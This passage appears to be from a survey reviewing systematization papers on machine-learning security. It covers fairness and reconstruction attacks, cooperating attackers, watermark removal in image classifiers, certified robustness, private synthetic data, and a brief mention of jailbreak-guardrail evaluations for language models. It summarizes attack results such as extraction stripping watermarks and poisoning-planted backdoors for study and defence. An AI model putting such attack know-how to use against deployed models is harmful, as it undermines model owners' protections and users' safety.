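The first was that *group fairness*, which makes a model treat groups such as men and women alike, would make data reconstruction harder. A fair model's outputs differ less between groups, and reconstruction exploits such differences. Duddu and colleagues trained models on census records with ten attributes to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. An attacker then tried to rebuild the records from the predictions. As predicted, the attacker's error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 when the model was fair, though its accuracy also fell from 84% to 78%. The effect disappeared with 20 or 30 attributes; they had expected it to fade as attributes were added.

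The second prediction was that publishing explanations would make distribution inference easier. The attacker saw only the explanations and had to tell whether women made up half of the training data or some other share. For most shares, the attacker did better than random guessing, which shows that explanations carry information about the training population. But the experiment did not compare this attack with one on the predictions that the model already gives out, so it does not show that publishing explanations adds to the risk.

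One result of the second test is also hard to reconcile with a separate test of model capacity. For one explanation method, accuracy fell as expected when the number of attributes rose, from 81% with 15 attributes to 50% with 35. But in the capacity test, the same method reached 70% with all 42 attributes. The paper does not discuss the difference.

Duddu and colleagues also compared their rule with the interactions in the literature and report that it agrees with most of them. They list eleven interactions that the rule does not cover, mostly because the defense and the risk share too few factors. The factors and the known interactions come from the same body of research, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for the rule.

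The meta-review lists no remaining concerns, and there is no reply from the authors. The reviewers praise the framework for "convincing evidence on why interactions happen", but the paper's limitations section states that the framework suggests correlation, not causation. The limitations section is the better guide here, because a table of published results can show that two things tend to occur together, but finding the cause requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed. *Amulet*, a 2025 paper that presents a software library for testing these interactions, notes that a comprehensive evaluation of several factors is still missing.

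SSG (2026), the research group of Duddu and Asokan, describes a related method, tested on a larger scale, for predicting whether developers can combine two defenses without weakening either. It was right about 27 of 30 combinations that nobody had tried before.

### Attackers who help one another

The 2024 framework treats each attacker as acting alone. In their follow-up at USENIX Security, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who cooperate. Someone looking for an input that fools a model may send it thousands of queries and discard every answer except the last. An attacker who wants to copy the model could use the discarded answers as training data, so the two have a reason to trade or to share the cost of the queries.

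Duddu, He and colleagues searched for papers that mention pairs of attacks and followed their citations. They collected 28 papers in which poisoning helps a later attack and 12 in which one attack on a finished model helps another. Poisoning can increase memorization, which many later attacks exploit. An attack on a finished model gives the attacker information, such as some of the training records or a working copy of the model. The researchers predict that one attack will help another when it supplies something the second needs, and they tested five cases that nobody had studied.

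| First attack | Second attack | Does the first help? (prediction) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Copying the model | No | With 5% of the data poisoned, the copy's accuracy on a set of 100 image classes fell from 56% to 35%. |
| Copying the model | Distribution inference | Yes | Accuracy in telling a 45% share of men from a 55% share rose from 70% to as much as 99% on celebrity photographs. |
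| Data reconstruction | Membership inference | Yes | The true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5%, then fell to 2.1% when the attacker used more reconstructed records. |
| Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | Yes | AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.74 on celebrity photographs. |
| Data reconstruction | Distribution inference | Yes | Accuracy rose from 63% to 88% in the best case and from 60% to 71% in the weakest. |

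In the three reconstruction cases, the first attacker had white-box access and passed the reconstructed records to a partner, who used them to train imitations of the target model. The benefit depends on what the partner lacks, since an attacker who already has the model's parameters gains nothing from someone else's copy of the model, and one who has all the training data doesn't need reconstructed records.

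All five results match the predictions, but four of them are weak evidence that the method can tell which attacks cooperate. It predicts cooperation for all 30 ordered pairs of attacks on a finished model, so always predicting cooperation would have done equally well on those four. Poisoning followed by copying is the only pair for which it predicts no benefit. In that test, poisoning also cut the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so the copy may have been worse mainly because the original was. But the copy also agreed with the original less often, on 40% of test images instead of 67%, which is more direct evidence that copying became harder.

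## Testing published methods under common conditions

A taxonomy relies on the scores in published papers, which are hard to compare because researchers who propose a method usually also choose the data, the attackers and the measure of success. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Line of Defense*, documented such choices in 183 papers on defenses against *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers with a pattern in the input. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), but only about 20% on ImageNet, a much harder collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Hardly any were tested against an attacker who knew about the defense.

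If one defense stops 95% of attacks in its original tests and another stops 90%, the first may be better or may have faced weaker attacks. Some SoK papers therefore retest published methods with the same data, attackers and measure of success. Abdullah et al. and Duddu et al. ran experiments only to check particular predictions, but the papers below retest a large part of a field.

### Watermarks in image classifiers

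A company that sells access to an image classifier may want to recognize stolen copies. It can embed a *model watermark*, a hidden message that the company can read with a secret key. *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested eleven watermarking schemes from nine papers.

Their definition of robustness compares the message read from the marked model with the message read from a model that an attacker has derived from it. A scheme is robust if the two messages agree almost completely, whatever the attack. A scheme that only indicates ownership could meet this definition by finding the mark in every model. Such a scheme therefore also needs *integrity*, meaning that the owner does not find the mark in models that others trained independently.

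An owner claims a model when the share of matching bits reaches a threshold. Many of the original papers gave no method for setting one, so Lukas and colleagues estimated thresholds by trying 100 keys per scheme on models without a watermark, allowing about a 5% chance of wrongly claiming a model without the watermark. The thresholds for CIFAR-10 ranged from 5% to 62%, so a 50% match is good evidence of copying under one scheme but not under another. A real accusation of theft would probably need a smaller chance of error and therefore a higher threshold, which would make the watermark easier to remove.

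The attacks came from a survey of 29 methods in three categories:

- Input preprocessing alters each image before it reaches the stolen model.
- Model modification changes the stolen model's parameters.
- Model extraction trains a new model on the original's answers. It usually needs only black-box access, while the other categories need white-box access.

An attack succeeded if it pushed the match below the threshold and lowered the model's accuracy by at most five percentage points. The owner and the attacker could each choose among several settings. The researchers assumed that both chose well, so that a scheme would not fail just because of a poor setting.

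None of the eleven schemes was robust on either dataset. Attackers could remove every watermark while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at most about three points on ImageNet. No single attack removed all the watermarks on ImageNet, but a combination of two attacks did so on both datasets. Extraction was the most effective category of attack. One extraction attack on the ImageNet model cost about $10 in rented computing time, compared with about $43 to train the model from scratch.

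The attackers did need suitable data. In the extraction tests they could use the whole training set, and on ImageNet they needed at least 500,000 images. Attackers who had only images from another source failed, because almost all the CIFAR-10 watermarks survived and the ImageNet copies were too inaccurate to be useful, so a thief without suitable images may still be caught.

The result also does not refute every claim in the original papers. Only three of the nine claimed robustness against any removal attack, and five did not specify whether their claim covered extraction. Some of the successful attacks were also new. One scheme marks a model by changing a small share of its answers while it is in use. On CIFAR-10, the only individual attack that removed this mark was one that Lukas and colleagues had designed against it, so re-running only old attacks might have made the scheme look robust.

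### Proofs that a prediction will not change

A model that withstands one set of attacks may still fail against the next. *Certified robustness* is a proof that no input change within a stated set can alter a model's prediction. Li, Xie and Li (2023) classify the methods for finding such proofs and compare them in a benchmark in *Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They deal mainly with white-box attackers who can make small changes to an input. In the most common version, the attacker may change every number in the input by at most ε. For an image whose color values run from 0 to 255, ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8. This ε is a distance, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

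The simplest method calculates the range of values that each neuron can produce. A *neuron* multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant. In the most common type, it then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a neuron with two inputs:

output = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5)

For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, the output is 0.9. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The output is lowest when x₁ is small and x₂ is large, and highest in the opposite case:

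lowest = 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4

highest = 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.4

If the model answers "cat" whenever the output is positive, no permitted change can alter that answer. The lowest value of the sum is 0.9 − 5ε, so the proof works for any ε below 0.18.

These bounds are exact for one neuron but become loose in a network, because the method treats neurons separately even when they share inputs. Suppose a model scores "cat" as 2x + 0.1 and "dog" as 2x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. "Cat" always wins by 0.1. But the separate ranges are 0.9 to 1.3 for "cat" and 0.8 to 1.2 for "dog", so based on the ranges alone, "dog" could win by as much as 0.3. The method therefore cannot certify the prediction, even though no x between 0.4 and 0.6 changes it.

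Such a method is *incomplete*, meaning that if it fails to certify a prediction, a harmful change may or may not exist. When a *complete* method fails, a harmful change does exist. One complete method splits the problem into cases according to whether each neuron's output is positive or 0. Within each case, the calculation is linear, so a computer can solve it exactly. But every undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Better ways of choosing and discarding cases help in practice, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case. Researchers therefore have to choose between tight bounds on small networks and loose bounds on large ones.

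For the largest models, the only methods that worked relied on random noise. They have the model classify many noisy copies of an image, take the most common answer, and calculate how much the image would have to change before another answer could become the most common. The guarantee applies to this noisy procedure, not to the original model, and holds with a chosen confidence such as 99.9%. It usually limits the total (Euclidean) size of a change. Dividing that limit by the square root of the number of color values in the image, about 388 for a typical ImageNet picture, gives the limit for each value. A certified distance of 1 therefore allows each value to change by less than one color step.

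Li, Xie and Li tested 17 methods that do not use noise on 14 CIFAR-10 models. The models came from seven network designs with 50 to about 200,000 neurons, each trained once on attacked images and once with a procedure that keeps the bounds tight. They gave each method 60 seconds per image to certify predictions on the same 100 images for ε = 8/255, and counted a timeout as a failure. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest networks.

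| Network | Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified, best complete method | Certified, interval method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons | On attacked images | 33% | 22% | 19% | 0% |
| 50 neurons | For tight bounds | 31% | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| About 200,000 neurons | On attacked images | 66% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| About 200,000 neurons | For tight bounds | 46% | 31% | 0% | 28% |

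A model's true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy a method can certify and the accuracy measured under a known attack. For the large network trained on attacked images, no method certified anything, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 41%. Training for tight bounds narrowed this range to between 28% and 31%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 66% to 46%. Models trained for one kind of proof also often do badly when certified with another.

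The zeros for complete methods are partly due to the test conditions. Li, Xie and Li chose the 60-second limit to favor fast methods, and they report that complete methods can handle networks of about 100,000 neurons in several minutes if the networks were suitably trained. The CIFAR-10 results also leave out α-β-CROWN, the complete verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2021 and 2022.

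Their leaderboard collects the best published results up to August 1, 2022. On MNIST, certified accuracy had reached 93% for ε = 0.3, which is high given that ε = 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform gray. On CIFAR-10, it was 68% for ε = 2/255 and 40% for ε = 8/255. For comparison, ordinary models at the time scored over 90% on unaltered images, and the best defenses without proofs kept over 65% accuracy under strong attacks. On ImageNet, the record was 38% for ε = 1/255. These figures are not a guide to the best methods of 2026.

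A certificate can also be wrong. Some complete verifiers ignored rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and researchers showed how to exploit those errors to produce false certificates.

### Synthetic data

A hospital that cannot share its patient records might release artificial ones with similar statistics. *Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods for generating such data into two families. Statistical methods summarize structured data, such as tables, movement records or social networks, then add noise to the summary and draw new records from it. Deep-learning methods train a neural network to generate data, often images, and add noise during training. The noise usually provides differential privacy in both families.

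The researchers observe that almost every paper seems to use its own measures of usefulness, which may favor its own method. They used six deep-learning methods to generate artificial versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then trained 13 kinds of classifier on the artificial images and tested them on real ones. They ran this benchmark without privacy, with privacy at ε = 10, 1 and 0.2, and again at ε = 10 with half the data. The table gives the accuracy at ε = 1.

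| Method | Digits, convolutional network | Digits, average of 11 simpler classifiers | Clothing, convolutional network | Clothing, average of 11 simpler classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | 83.9% | 66.6% | 72.4% | 58.9% |
| DPGEN | 97.6% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 21.3% |
| DP-Sinkhorn | 61.9% | 33.6% | 56.3% | 38.5% |
| DPGAN | 58.6% | 27.0% | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| DP-CGAN | 25.3% | 15.5% | 18.0% | 21.0% |
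| GS-WGAN | 13.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 19.8% |

Hu and colleagues recommend DP-MERF as an all-purpose method because it was the only one with consistently high accuracy. It adds noise once, to averages computed from the real data, then trains a generator to match the noisy averages, which takes only seconds. DPGEN was better for images of digits with a convolutional network (a standard type for images), but failed on images of clothing.

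At ε = 10, however, DPGEN was the most accurate method on both datasets. Testing only at that level would have led to a different recommendation, which would have been a poor one for anyone who needs strong privacy. By the formula given earlier, ε = 10 allows a membership adversary an advantage of more than 0.999, compared with 0.46 at ε = 1.

The selection of methods also affects the ranking. Hu and colleagues considered only methods with public code, and dropped any that would not run or gave markedly different results from those published. This protects the original authors from blame for a faulty re-run, but it also means that the methods whose published claims are hardest to reproduce are excluded instead of ranked low.

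In their meta-review, the reviewers praise the practical guidance and list independent confirmation of earlier results among the contributions. They also asked the authors to explain why there were no experiments on tabular data, and the authors answer in the paper that an earlier benchmark had covered it. The advice to use DP-MERF is therefore based on two datasets of small grayscale images, and a hospital with tables of patient records would need other evidence.

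### Cost, and the move to language models

In *Cryptographic Neural-Network Computation*, Ng and Chow (2023) compare 53 papers on running or training a neural network without revealing the data to the other parties. They divide the papers into three groups with different security assumptions. Sixteen papers use only homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Nineteen have the parties compute a prediction jointly. The other 18 rely on several servers that must not collude, and 12 of these papers also support training. Many protocols gain speed by replacing functions that are slow to compute under encryption with simpler ones, which can reduce accuracy. Ng and Chow re-tested leading systems over a wide-area network, where a protocol that exchanges many messages is much slower than inside one data center. They left out trusted hardware. They also left out membership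 inference, because hiding the computation does not stop a model's answers from leaking information.

SoK papers have since applied the format to language models. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, classify guardrails along six dimensions and evaluate their security, efficiency and effect on usefulness. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) covers the models themselves.

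### The testers' own choices

Under common conditions, authors can't pick the test that suits their own method, but whoever runs the comparison still has to choose a test. The choice of dataset alone can change the result. Lukas and colleagues found that a watermark that survived an attack on CIFAR-10 might not survive the same attack on ImageNet, and vice versa. They recommend testing on both small and large datasets.

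Abad and colleagues found the same problem with backdoor defenses. Their paper has "SoK" in its title, but it is a November 2025 preprint and not one of the symposium's papers. They read the 183 papers and ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, three datasets, four network designs and 16 defenses by the abstract's count (the list of contributions has 15). Defenses that looked highly effective on easy datasets did substantially worse on harder ones and against stealthier attacks. But each defense kept its own assumptions about what the defender knows and can do instead of sharing a single threat model, so one defense may score higher than another because it assumes a defender with more knowledge or capabilities.

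Negative results stay valid longer than rankings. One successful attack permanently refutes a claim of robustness under the stated conditions, while a recommendation such as the one for DP-MERF becomes outdated once someone publishes a better method. A sound proof for a given model also stays valid, but a better verifier may certify more of the same model's predictions, so its certified accuracy can rise.

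A negative result covers only the schemes that existed when the tests were run, even if it still holds for them. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) presents TwinMark, a watermark meant to carry over into copies trained on a model's outputs. This kind of theft defeated most of the older schemes. The paper also cites *Neural Dehydration* (2024), an attack for erasing watermarks with limited data, which may weaken the protection that the 2022 tests found against thieves without suitable images. Lukas and colleagues and Li, Xie and Li both released their test software, so researchers can repeat the old comparisons with newer methods. They would also need to add newer attacks, because a scheme designed after 2022 may be tuned to pass the 2022 tests.
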